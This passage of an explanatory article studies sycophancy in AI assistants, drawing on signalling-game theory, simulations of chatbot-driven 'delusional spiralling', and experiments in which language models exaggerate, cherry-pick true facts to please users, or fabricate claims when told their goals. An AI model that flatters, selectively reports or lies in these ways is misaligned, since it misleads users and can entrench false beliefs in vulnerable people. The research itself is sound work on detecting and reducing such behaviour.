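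The same thing can happen with a moderate bias. Suppose the best share of the user's savings to invest is 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, each equally likely, and the assistant is rewarded most when she invests 0.12 more than that. It has two words, A and B, and at first uses them equally often whatever the best share is, so she invests 0.50 after either. Now suppose that by chance it says A 60 per cent of the time when the best share is 0.9. Her best response is to invest 0.515 after A and 0.483 after B. The assistant now gets slightly more reward for saying A when the best share is 0.5 or higher, and for saying B when it is 0.1 or 0.3. Learning reinforces both differences. Eventually the assistant says A only when the best share is 0.5 or higher and B only when it is 0.1 or 0.3, and the user invests 0.70 after A and 0.20 after B.

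When the sender has no bias, Calvano and colleagues prove that any rule it settles on must be highly informative. Each message covers a group of consecutive states, the middle state has its own message, and neighbouring groups differ in size by at most one state. With 21 states, the least informative such rule has groups of one, two, three and four states on each side of the middle. It still provides 98 per cent of the benefit of full honesty.

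In the main simulations without bias, the sender never reached full honesty, even when it started out fully honest. While the sender experiments, any message might be a random trial, so the receiver reacts cautiously. The sender learns to offset this caution by exaggerating, and ends up sending the same message for different extreme states. Reducing the experimentation very slowly nearly always prevented this.

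### More communication than an equilibrium allows

Calvano and colleagues prove that a sender whose bias is larger than half the distance between neighbouring states never settles on any of Crawford and Sobel's equilibria. It could settle only near an equilibrium, so its language must keep changing.

They simulated this with biases of 0.1 and 0.2. The sender grouped the highest states under shared messages, as in the equilibrium with intervals. Below them, almost every state had its own message at any given moment, but the messages' meanings kept changing. In each of these states, the sender drifted towards a message it was using for a higher state, because that would make the receiver do more. The receiver noticed and lowered her response to that message. Meanwhile, the sender stopped using the lowest state's message. That message lost its meaning, and the sender then began using it for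 states near the middle.

On average, both sides did better than in the best equilibrium. This is possible because in an equilibrium the sender can't gain by changing its message. The learning sender always can, but it takes time to discover how, and by then the receiver has adjusted. Both sides benefit from this delay because vagueness hurts them both in this game. Crawford and Sobel's limit on communication therefore applies to a sender that has finished adjusting, which the learning sender never does. The lack of a stable equilibrium is a theorem, but the higher payoffs come from simulations at two levels of bias.

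The receiver probably has to learn quickly. Calvano and colleagues show that their results survive if she learns the rule herself, as long as she learns faster than the sender. If she learned more slowly, they expect communication to get worse and perhaps collapse, because she would be interpreting messages by outdated meanings. Condorelli and Furlan's receiver had to learn from its own payoffs, and it and the sender did settle into equilibria, although their game also had far fewer states. A person who asks an assistant about one business plan learns more slowly than the receiver in either study.

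Learning also moves away from babbling only if the sender's reward depends on the state. Suppose the assistant in the two-word example got a higher rating the more the user invested, whether the plan was good or bad. Once the user invested 0.515 after hearing A and 0.483 after hearing B, the assistant would get a higher rating for saying A in all five states. It would learn to say A almost every time, and the user would go back to investing 0.50.

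## Simulated conversations: what a rational user comes to believe

The receiver in Calvano and colleagues' simulations always knows the sender's current rule. Someone who talks to a chatbot about her health usually doesn't know how it picks its replies, and may mistake one chosen to please her for a fair sample of the evidence. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates such conversations with a user who applies Bayes' rule perfectly. When she believed the chatbot was impartial, she often became nearly certain of something false, in some cases even when the chatbot told her only true things. Knowing that it might be sycophantic protected her almost completely.

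The simulations were meant to explain *delusional spiralling*, in which long conversations with a chatbot leave people very sure of outlandish beliefs. In one case, Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, came to believe within weeks that he was trapped in a false universe. The Human Line Project had documented almost 300 such cases.

### The rules of the simulation

The state is a yes-or-no fact, such as whether vaccines are safe. In the simulation they are safe, but the user starts out only 50 per cent sure that they are. Each round has four steps.

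1. The user states an opinion, which she draws at random according to her belief. If she is 60 per cent sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so with probability 0.6.
2. The chatbot sees two new pieces of evidence, such as two headlines. Each is reassuring with probability 0.6 if vaccines are safe and 0.4 if they are dangerous.
3. The chatbot reports one headline. An impartial reply picks one at random and reports it truthfully. With probability π, the *sycophancy rate*, the chatbot instead gives the reply that most strengthens the opinion she has just stated, whether or not it is true.
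4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule. A naive user assumes that every reply is impartial.

The chatbot only supports what the user said in the current round. It has no information about whether vaccines are safe and isn't set up to convince her of either view. Chandra and colleagues count a conversation as a *catastrophic delusional spiral* if she becomes at least 99 per cent sure of the falsehood at any point in 100 rounds.

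### One round by hand

Suppose the user says she has doubts about the flu vaccine. One of the day's two headlines reports a study that found no harm, and the other reports a child's severe allergic reaction. Both are true. An impartial chatbot is equally likely to mention either, but a sycophantic one mentions the allergic reaction.

The naive user treats this as a headline picked at random. Her probability that vaccines are safe becomes

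(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.40

She is now 60 per cent sure that vaccines are dangerous. That makes her more likely to voice doubts in the next round, which makes the chatbot more likely to look for another alarming headline. A second alarming headline would make her 69 per cent sure. Each alarming reply multiplies the odds of danger by 1.5, and each reassuring one divides them by 1.5. She passes 99 per cent once she has heard 12 more alarming replies than reassuring ones.

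If vaccines are safe, at least one of the two headlines is alarming on 64 per cent of days. A chatbot that always looked for an alarming headline could therefore show her a true one on 64 per cent of days, compared with 40 per cent for an impartial chatbot.

### How often the user becomes certain of a falsehood

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations at each of 11 sycophancy rates, from 0 to 1. Very few naive users spiralled with an impartial chatbot, but half did when every reply was sycophantic. Results for the rates in between can be calculated from the settings, because a naive user's belief depends only on how many more replies have pointed one way than the other. The table gives the calculated percentage of naive users who spiral within 100 rounds. Its last column covers a comparison, also run by Chandra and colleagues, in which the sycophantic replies are replaced with random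 ones that ignore both the evidence and what the user thinks.

| Share of replies that are not impartial | Sycophantic, may invent facts | Sycophantic, true facts only | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 3% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 8% | 2% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 6% | 5% |
| 0.8 | 44% | 12% | 14% |
| 1 | 50% | 15% | 23% |

The comparison with random replies isolates the effect of sycophancy. Random replies are also unreliable, but they don't follow the user's opinion, so an early mistake doesn't make supporting replies more likely. The simulated rates were significantly higher with sycophantic inventions than with random ones at every level above zero.

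Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, reran the same model with 50 rounds and 5,000 conversations at each sycophancy rate. When the conversations ended, 44.5 per cent of naive users were deluded at a rate of 0.8 and 50.6 per cent at a rate of 1.

Whether a deluded user tends to recover also depends on the sycophancy rate, π. Once she is nearly sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so almost every round, and only the impartial replies can reassure her. Reassuring replies then make up 0.6 × (1 − π) of the total. If π is above one sixth, that is less than half, and the conversation tends to keep her deluded.

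*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) finds a similar threshold in a model that treats the conversation as a physical feedback system. The strength of the feedback equals the chatbot's tendency to echo the user, multiplied by her liking for flattery. When the feedback is below the threshold, the belief of a user with no initial leaning returns to 50 per cent. At twice the threshold, it settles at about 90 per cent one way or the other. But this user would return to 50 per cent even without a chatbot, whereas a Bayesian would keep what she had learned. The existence of a threshold is therefore more informative than its exact position.

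### A chatbot that tells only the truth

The first remedy that Chandra and colleagues tested prevents the chatbot from inventing anything, so a sycophantic reply must be one of the two true headlines. This cuts the calculated rate of spiralling from 31 to 6 per cent when half the replies are sycophantic, and from 50 to 15 per cent when all of them are. In the simulations, the rate was still significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic.

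The restriction helps because the chatbot sometimes has no headline that agrees with the user. On 36 per cent of days both headlines are reassuring, so the user hears a reassuring one even if she has just voiced doubts. The restriction doesn't remove the effect because the naive user is mistaken about how the chatbot chose the headline, and checking whether the headline is true doesn't correct that mistake.

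Ghosh and colleagues regard a chatbot that cherry-picks true facts as harder to deal with than one that invents them, which seems to conflict with the table. In their model, facts picked to match the user's belief add to the chatbot's echoing of that belief, whereas in Chandra and colleagues' model they replace invented facts. Ghosh and colleagues suggest testing a chatbot by starting several separate conversations, each time uncertain but leaning slightly in a different direction. If the chatbot offers conflicting evidence across the conversations, it may be sycophantic. This test could expose selective truth-telling that a fact-checker would miss.

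### A user who has been warned

The second remedy is to warn the user. She now knows how a sycophantic reply works but not how often the chatbot gives one, and at first she considers every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. After each reply, she updates her beliefs about vaccines and the sycophancy rate together.

On average, warned users learned roughly how sycophantic their chatbot was. They discounted the replies of a very sycophantic chatbot, so their belief stayed near 50 per cent, but they became increasingly sure of the truth when the chatbot was mostly impartial. Their rate of spiralling never rose above roughly 1.5 per cent, though it was significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot when the sycophancy rate was between 0.1 and 0.5. It fell at sycophancy rates of 0.6 and above, because constant agreement is easy to notice. If a user voiced each opinion equally often, an impartial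 chatbot would agree with her ten times in a row only about once in a thousand tries.

A rational user still faces some risk because she can't tell which replies the chatbot picked to please her. A run of agreeable answers might mean that the chatbot is sycophantic or that she is right. If the chatbot is moderately sycophantic, she has good reason to keep listening, but she will occasionally be misled.

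Combining the remedies left the rate significantly above the baseline at sycophancy rates of 0.2 and higher. A truthful sycophant misled warned users more often than one that invented facts. Chandra and colleagues suggest this is because selecting among true facts is harder to detect. If a user voiced each opinion equally often, a chatbot that made every reply as agreeable as the facts allow would still contradict them about a quarter of the time, so it would look less suspicious than one that never disagreed.

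### What would survive if the user knew the rule exactly

The chatbot's rule in the simulation is fixed, whereas in an equilibrium or in Cheng and Reshidi's model it would be chosen as a best response. Chandra and colleagues use a *cognitive hierarchy*, in which each party understands only the level below. The naive user assumes the chatbot is impartial, the sycophantic chatbot picks replies that would please a naive user, and the warned user understands how that chatbot picks its replies. The hierarchy ends there, so the chatbot keeps giving replies designed for a naive user even when a warned user has stopped believing them.

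Bayes' rule limits how any chatbot could change the beliefs of a rational user who knew exactly how it chose its replies. Before she reads a reply, her current belief must equal the average of the beliefs it might leave her with, weighted by how likely she thinks each is to result. Otherwise she could predict which way she would change her mind, and should have changed it already.

Suppose a user who thinks vaccines are equally likely to be safe or dangerous has just voiced doubts about them. The chatbot reports only true headlines, but it always picks the one that best agrees with what she said. It would find an alarming headline on 64 per cent of days if vaccines are safe and 84 per cent if they are dangerous. Averaging the two gives her a 74 per cent chance of hearing an alarming headline and a 26 per cent chance of a reassuring one.

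| Reply | Naive user's belief that vaccines are safe | Belief of a user who knows the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming headline | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Reassuring headline | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The naive user moves towards her stated doubts on average, but a user who knows the chatbot's selection rule doesn't. A reassuring headline shifts the informed user's belief a long way because she can infer that both headlines were reassuring. She learns slightly more from this chatbot than from an impartial one. If vaccines are safe, one reply raises her belief in their safety to 0.526 on average, compared with 0.520 after an impartial reply. In this model, selective truth-telling misleads a user only if she misunderstands how the chatbot selects headlines.

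A user who knows the rule can still become certain of a falsehood by bad luck, but this is rare. If her beliefs are correct probabilities, then when she first becomes 99 per cent sure that vaccines are dangerous, she is right at least 99 times in 100. If 1,000 conversations took place in a world where vaccines are dangerous and 1,000 in a world where they are safe, at most 1,000 users in the first world could become that sure, so at most about 10 in the second could. This limit of about 1 per cent holds for any rule and any length of conversation. An impartial chatbot misleads 0.7 per cent of users within 100 rounds, so sycophancy could add at most 0.3 percentage points over the same period.

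The same limit applies to Chandra and colleagues' warned user if her rate of spiralling is averaged over all the sycophancy rates she considered possible. Her rate of spiralling can exceed 1 per cent at some sycophancy rates only if it is below 1 per cent at others. They compare her situation to Bayesian persuasion, but the sender in Bayesian persuasion succeeds because the receiver will act on a modest belief, such as one half in the business-plan example. Spiralling requires a belief of 99 per cent, which leaves far less room to mislead her.

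High rates of spiralling therefore depend on the user being wrong about the chatbot. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) also traces distorted beliefs to a Bayesian user who wrongly assumes impartial sampling. In Conlon and Schwardmann's model of slanted advice, users who know the average slant correct for it on average, while those who underestimate it don't. Even users who know the average slant can go wrong with a particular AI system. If systems overstate the number of customers by 10 on average but one user's system overstates it by 15, she will treat the extra 5 as evidence.

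Even a user who fully understood the chatbot's rule would lose information when it invents replies. If it invents every reply to match her opinion, and she knows this, she learns nothing from it, though she isn't misled either.

### Ignorance and delusion in the next conversation

The difference between ignorance and delusion changes how to read Konigsberg's main result. In his extension of the model, the user talks to a friend for 10 rounds after using the chatbot. When the user was naive, a fully sycophantic chatbot left the friend's average belief in the truth 11.4 percentage points lower than an impartial one did. The gap was still 9.8 points when the user had been warned, although fewer than 0.2 per cent of warned users were deluded. Konigsberg concludes that vigilance protects the user but does little to protect the people she talks to.

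However, his measure doesn't separate false beliefs from missing knowledge. Half of the naive users are sure of the truth and half are sure of the falsehood, while the warned users have learned nothing and remain at 50 per cent. Both groups have the same average belief, so their friends do about equally badly on average. But the warned user has no false conviction to pass on. Her friend only misses what the user would have learned from an impartial chatbot. That loss is real, but the friend needs a better source of information more than protection from the user.

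### How close this is to real conversations

Chandra and colleagues estimate from *SycEval* that real sycophancy rates are between 50 and 70 per cent, but in most of the cases that benchmark counted as sycophantic, the model changed its answer to a correct one. The calculated delusion rates also do not forecast how many people will become deluded, because they apply to users who start out undecided, treat every reply as independent evidence and hear about nothing else for 100 rounds.

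Chandra and colleagues describe their ideal users as an upper limit on how well people could resist sycophancy. This is doubtful for the naive user, because she gives every reply its full weight. If a more stubborn person updated her belief half as much after each reply, alarming replies would have to outnumber reassuring ones by 23 before she became 99 per cent sure. She would also learn the truth more slowly from an impartial chatbot.

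Logs of real conversations support the idea of a feedback loop. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) studied 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analysed such conversations and found that chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6 per cent of their messages, while users did so in 15.3 per cent of theirs. A statistical model in which each side influenced the other fitted the logs much better than one in which the chatbot didn't influence the user. The evidence comes from people who had already come to harm, so it doesn't show how common such loops are, and the better fit doesn't prove that the chatbots caused the beliefs.

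Moore and colleagues also found that 37.5 per cent of chatbot messages in the logs attributed grand significance to the user or her ideas. In the simulation, such praise could influence her only as evidence about the state. Chandra and colleagues note that Torres and another user, Allan Brooks, came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but continued to spiral. A warned Bayesian would rarely do so, which suggests that their suspicions came too late or that flattery affected them in ways Bayes' rule doesn't describe.

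## Experiments on language models: do they communicate as the theory predicts?

The chatbot in Chandra and colleagues' simulations followed a rule the researchers had written. Other researchers have used real language models as senders to find out what rules they follow. In Crawford and Sobel's game, the models revealed far more than a sender would in any equilibrium. But in tests closer to ordinary conversation, models often shifted their answers towards the user's opinion, and some became more agreeable when they had information about the user.

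### A language model as the biased adviser

Hasani Balyani and colleagues adapted Crawford and Sobel's game to test language models. Each prompt gave the model a state between 0 and 1, the receiver's goal, and the size of the difference between that goal and the model's own (the bias), then asked for one short message. They tested the models on the same 200 randomly drawn states at five levels of bias. The prompt had three versions: a neutral one, one that told the model to maximise its own payoff, and one that stressed honesty.

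The team fixed this design in advance for GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B. They later added four models that reason before answering (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K3) and two further prompts, for 39,569 messages in total. A statistical program played the receiver. For each model, it learned which states usually led to which messages, and chose the best action for the receiver.

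The table compares the information in the messages with that in the most informative equilibrium, on a scale from 0 (babbling) to 1 (full revelation). It leaves out Llama, which broke the required format in 16 per cent of its messages.

| Bias b | Intervals in equilibrium | Information in equilibrium | Information in the models' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Full revelation | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
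| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models' messages carried less information as the bias grew, as the theory predicts, but at a bias of 0.12 they still carried 4.5 times the equilibrium amount. The models mostly reported the true state plus their own bias. If the state was 0.30 and the bias 0.12, the typical message was 0.42. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5 per cent of messages were within 0.002 of the state plus the bias. The wording of the prompt made almost no difference, and the models added their bias even when the prompt stressed honesty.

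How truthful these messages are depends on the reader. The program had learned each model's habit and could subtract the bias, so the exaggeration gained the sender nothing. A person who took 0.42 at face value would invest 0.12 too much, which is exactly what the sender wants. The models' behaviour could therefore be either a transparent habit or one step of strategic reasoning about a credulous reader. The models weren't told how the receiver would interpret the message, so the experiment can't distinguish the two.

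In a laboratory study by Cai and Wang (2006), which Hasani Balyani and colleagues cite, people playing this game also often conveyed more than the most informative equilibrium allows.

### Telling the models how many intervals to use

One of the added prompts included the number of intervals in the most informative equilibrium. With this prompt, Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct interval in 84 to 99 per cent of its messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 did so in 65 to 80 per cent. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 did so in 20 to 64 per cent. The four models without extended reasoning almost never named a correct interval.

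The other added prompt overstated the number of intervals by two, and no equilibrium has that many. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored this number and named an interval from the true equilibrium in 9 to 35 per cent of its messages, while no other model did so in more than 2 per cent. GPT-5.5 usually followed the incorrect hint, sending labels such as "Interval 9". So GPT-5.5 may have computed the equilibrium when the hint was correct, or it may have reproduced a formula from its training data.

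Using the intervals made the sender worse off, with the correct hint raising its loss in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and bias. This is because the program fitted its interpretation to all of a model's messages after the model had sent them, which in effect gave the sender the power of commitment. A sender with that power does best in this game by revealing everything. The results therefore don't show what the models would do if being vague lowered their loss. Hasani Balyani and colleagues name that as the next experiment to run.

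### An error in reading the messages

The team's original analysis produced the opposite result about which models could produce the equilibrium. The program took the first number in each message and fitted a straight line between that number and the state. This worked while the messages were bare numbers, but after the hint, some messages named an interval's position and others gave its endpoints. The program put both on the same scale, reading "Interval 7" as 7 and an interval from 0.51 to 0.74 as 0.51.

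At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated the exact equilibrium intervals in 80 per cent of its messages, but the program counted only two intervals and calculated an information level of 0.17. After the correction, it counted six intervals and calculated a level of 0.54, close to the equilibrium value of 0.53.

As a more durable safeguard, the team searched the text of each message for a correct interval, without using a fitted model. They also found that a program that represented messages only by their general meaning couldn't read numerical values, so it made nearly full revelation look like babbling. Anyone who measures how much a chatbot's answers reveal could make the same mistake, since ordinary answers vary in format far more than these messages did.

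### Stated payoffs and trained incentives

The prompt in this experiment described a payoff, but the models received no reward for the receiver's action, and nothing in the game changed their weights. In Condorelli and Furlan's simulations, by contrast, the sender learned its strategy from payoffs and usually settled into an equilibrium with coarse messages. Their algorithms were much simpler than a language model, so the comparison is only suggestive.

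A payoff stated in a prompt is a different kind of incentive from the training rewards that can produce sycophancy. The receiver in the game also never expressed an opinion for the models to agree with. The same model could therefore reveal almost everything in the game and still flatter a user who describes her business plan. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50 per cent more than people did, including when users mentioned manipulating or deceiving others.

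A more direct test would train a language model on its payoffs in the interval game, with a receiver who discounts exaggeration, and then repeat the original prompts. If the model became vague, that would show that how a model is given an incentive matters more than how large the incentive is.

### When the receiver can check some claims

A payoff in a prompt can still have a large effect. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) describes a game called MixTalk, in which models that were told their goals sometimes lied outright. The sender represents a job applicant, a patient making an insurance claim or someone selling a used car. It has 12 or 24 facts about the case, half of which the receiver can check. Its goal is to get the receiver to judge some of them accurately and overrate others.

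The receiver reads the message, makes a limited number of checks that each reduce its payoff, and estimates every fact. Each claim slightly reduces the sender's payoff, and the sender is penalized if a check exposes a lie. Five models played both roles, with 90 games for each pairing. The table shows results for the games with 12 facts. *Fabrication* measures false claims about checkable facts, *exaggeration* measures false claims about uncheckable facts, and *omission* measures what the sender left out. All three are weighted by importance.

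| Model | Fabrication | Exaggeration | Omission | Payoff as sender | Payoff as receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.47 | −0.20 |

Lying earned the senders little. GPT-5 mini fabricated one fifth as much as Grok and earned the same payoff. GPT-4.1 mini, the only model without extended reasoning, stated nothing false and earned just 0.06 less than the best sender. As a receiver, it made estimates about as accurate as the other models' but did badly because it spent at least twice as much on checks as any of them.

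In the games with 24 facts, Kimi fabricated as much as before and receivers caught it more often. Grok halved its fabrication to 0.09 and became the best sender.

To isolate the effect of credibility, Mahmud and colleagues reran the game under two other sets of rules, with Grok as sender and GPT-5 mini as receiver. In the cheap-talk version, the sender could make any claim without penalty and the receiver couldn't check anything, and fabrication and exaggeration rose sharply. In the disclosure version, the receiver saw the true value of every fact the sender mentioned. Fabrication nearly disappeared, but the sender left out more of the unfavourable facts.

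The receiver's estimates were most accurate under disclosure and least accurate under cheap talk. As claims became less credible, the receiver assumed worse values for omitted facts and rejected more true claims. Suspicion therefore also harms honest senders by making their true claims less persuasive.

These changes are mostly in the direction theory predicts, but disclosure did not lead the sender to reveal everything. The unravelling argument requires the receiver to treat silence as bad news. In MixTalk, a sender might stay silent about a good fact to avoid the cost of a claim, so silence is weaker evidence of bad news. The rerun also involved only one pair of models, and another pair might respond differently.

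Receivers can improve without further training. Mahmud and colleagues recorded how often the most successful receiver in each game had checked each kind of claim, and added these rates to Grok's prompt. In the larger games, Grok's payoff rose by 6.5 per cent, mainly because it spent less on checks.

### Do models agree more when they know the user?

A sender can tailor its message to the user's type only if it can infer that type. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) tested this with real conversations in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges asked a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 Mini their ordinary questions, averaging 90 each. The researchers then asked models for advice and political explanations, with and without these conversations in the prompt.

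The advice questions came from ten posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Forum members had judged every poster to be in the wrong. Jain and colleagues counted an answer as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o labelled the answers, and its labels matched the majority of three human judges in 81.5 per cent of a sample. The table gives the share of sycophantic answers without context, then the estimated change in percentage points when the prompt included the user's conversations or a short profile extracted from them.

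| Model | No context | With the user's conversations | With a profile of the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |

Information about the user explains at most part of this. Unrelated conversations of the same length, which contained nothing about the user, raised sycophancy by 15 points in Llama, 9 in Gemini and 5 in GPT-4.1 Mini. In the two models where the researchers measured it, how well the model understood the user's personality had no significant effect. The profiles also came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which a model might treat as a request to be supportive.

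The political explanations fit the theory better. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini each explained a possible government policy on topics such as immigration and taxes. Participants rated how close each explanation was to their own views, from 1 to 4. They also rated how accurately the model had guessed those views from their conversations, from −2 (very inaccurate) to +2 (very accurate), with 0 if it made no guess.

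Adding the conversations had no significant effect by itself. But each extra point of accuracy in the model's guess was associated with an explanation 0.20 points closer to the user's views for Claude and 0.12 points closer for GPT-4.1 Mini. A model with a very accurate guess gave explanations about a quarter to half a point closer than a model that made no guess.

We would expect this pattern if models mirror views they have correctly inferred, but generous raters could also produce it. Someone who gives high marks to everything would rate both the guess and the explanation highly. The regression, as Jain and colleagues describe it, has no separate term for how such people rated the explanations written *without* context. Mirroring also isn't always sycophancy, if sycophancy means departing from the model's best estimate. Many policies could answer the question, and a model can choose one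 the user likes without saying anything false.

The study leaves open whether context makes models more honest with users who want honesty. In the example with praise-seekers and accuracy-seekers, knowing the user's type improved the answers in one population and worsened them in another. Researchers could test this by sorting users by how they reacted to earlier criticism. *Ask Don't Tell*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that the phrasing of a user's input also affects how sycophantic models are.

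### Separating agreement from reasonable updating

To separate sycophancy from reasonable updating, *BASIL* compares how a model responds to an opinion from the user and to the same opinion from someone else. It also checks whether the model's probabilities are consistent with each other.

Suppose a model estimates that a negotiation has a 40 per cent chance of ending in a deal, and that a friendly remark occurs in 60 per cent of negotiations that end in a deal and 30 per cent of those that don't. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a deal after such a remark is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.18), or 57 per cent. The researchers ask the model for this probability, then ask again after adding that a named third party expects a deal, and again after adding that the user does. If the three answers are 50, 52 and 60 per cent, the rise from 52 to 60 is the effect of the opinion being the user's rather than a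 third party's. In this example, the rise also brings the answer closer to the 57 per cent given by Bayes' rule.

The researchers measured these steps in log-odds on three tasks: predicting how conversations end, judging whether actions are moral, and judging whether they are acceptable in a given culture. The table's last column shows what a 50 per cent probability would become with the user's extra effect.

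| Model | Shift for a third party's opinion | Further shift if the opinion is the user's | From 50 per cent to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 | 76% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 | 65% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 59% |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 | 55% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 52% |

For GPT-4o mini, about four fifths of the total shift also occurs when the opinion belongs to a third party. A test that only added the user's opinion would count the whole shift as sycophancy. The extra shift when the opinion is the user's is statistically significant in every model, but in the last two it is so small that a user would hardly notice it.

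The comparison may overstate or understate sycophancy. A user may know more about her own negotiation than a stranger does, so her opinion might deserve extra weight. But a prompt that mentions only one outside opinion may suggest that the user shares it, so the third party's effect may already include some sycophancy.

Sycophancy usually increased a model's error when the model had already updated too far. In Mistral, for example, the typical error rose by 0.08 in such cases but fell by 0.36 when the model had updated too little.

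The researchers also trained the smallest Llama model to give probabilities that follow Bayes' rule. Training on its most consistent answers largely stopped it from favouring the user, cutting the extra effect of the user's opinion from 1.16 to 0.12. But the model also began deferring to other people, and the effect of a third party's opinion rose from about zero to 0.66. A second method, which rewarded the more consistent of two answers, left a larger extra user effect of 0.41 but reduced the total shift slightly more.

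*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) identifies a related risk, which is that reducing sycophancy could also make a model less responsive to good reasons. The paper treats agreement with a false claim as a failure of the general process by which models revise answers in the light of new information. A test for conversations should penalise both failures. *FIGS* (2026) does this with a judge model that marks reversals made under pressure without new reasons, and refusals to change an answer when the user gives a good reason.

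### When agreeing costs someone else

In most tests, agreeing with the user harms nobody else in the conversation. Ben Natan and Tsur (2026), in *Not Your Typical Sycophant*, changed this by asking models to settle a bet between the user and a friend. For each of 100 factual questions, they gave one person the correct answer and the other an incorrect one. They varied who was right and whose answer came first, and gave each version to each model 50 times. A model that favours neither person should name the user as the winner half the time.

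The table averages their results over the two orders.

| Model | Ruled against the user when she was right | Ruled for the user when she was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 17% | 3% |
| Mistral Large | 15% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 6% | 18% |

GPT-4o and Gemini favoured the user overall, while Claude and Mistral favoured the friend. All four tended to favour whichever answer came last. When the user was wrong, Gemini still named her the winner 12.5 per cent of the time if the user's answer came first and 23.9 per cent if it came last. A test that always puts the user's opinion at the end of the prompt would therefore overstate sycophancy.

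Ben Natan and Tsur then removed the bet. The user reported either her own answer or a friend's and asked whether that person was right. The preference for the friend disappeared, and three of the four models were significantly more likely to say yes to the user's own answer.

One possible explanation is that training for fairness made Claude and Mistral overcompensate when agreeing with the user would cost someone else. In the theory's terms, the sender's payoff would then include the friend's loss. But removing the bet also removed the competing answer from the prompt, so the models could only accept or reject one answer instead of comparing two. To separate the two explanations, researchers could present both answers as a disagreement in which nobody loses anything.

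### Weighing information against kindness

The other experiments compare a model's messages with a benchmark. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, worked backwards from the messages to the goals that would best explain them. They used a model of politeness that Yoon and colleagues (2020) had developed for people. A speaker has tasted someone's cake, thinks it deserves between one and five stars, and must choose among eight descriptions, such as "terrible" or "not amazing". The value of a description is

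value = w₁ × information + w₂ × kindness + w₃ × impression

Information is the logarithm of the probability that the listener assigns to the true rating. Kindness is the rating that the listener expects. Impression measures how well the description makes the speaker seem to balance the two in a chosen way. Descriptions with higher values are more likely to be chosen, and the researchers estimate the weights that best fit the choices.

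For example, ignore impression and suppose the cake deserves one star. After "terrible", the listener gives one star a probability of 0.8 and expects 1.2 stars. After "not amazing", the figures are 0.3 and 2.2, and after "good" they are 0.02 and 4. A speaker who puts a weight of 0.8 on information and 0.2 on kindness does best with "terrible". The best choice is "not amazing" with weights of 0.45 and 0.55, and "good" with weights of 0.2 and 0.8. We can therefore infer a speaker's weights from the speaker's choices, at least if the speaker behaves roughly as the formula assumes.

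Murthy and colleagues gave this task to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Without special instructions, the models with extended reasoning projected more concern for being informative than those without it. On a scale from 0 (only kindness) to 1 (only information), the projected balance was 0.23 higher with a small amount of reasoning, and a medium amount did not raise it more.

When the prompt told the models to make someone feel good rather than give informative feedback, they gave less weight to being informative and more to the impression they made, and they projected more kindness. Murthy and colleagues had proposed this combination as a signature of sycophancy. Because the models were told to please, the result shows that the method can detect flattery, but not that the models flatter by default. The researchers suggest testing the method on models trained to be sycophantic.

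Instructions changed the models' behaviour more than people's here, whereas in the interval game a prompt to maximise payoff had almost the same effect as a prompt to be honest. The difference may be because "make someone feel good" specifies fairly directly what to write, while "maximise your payoff" leaves the model to work out a strategy.

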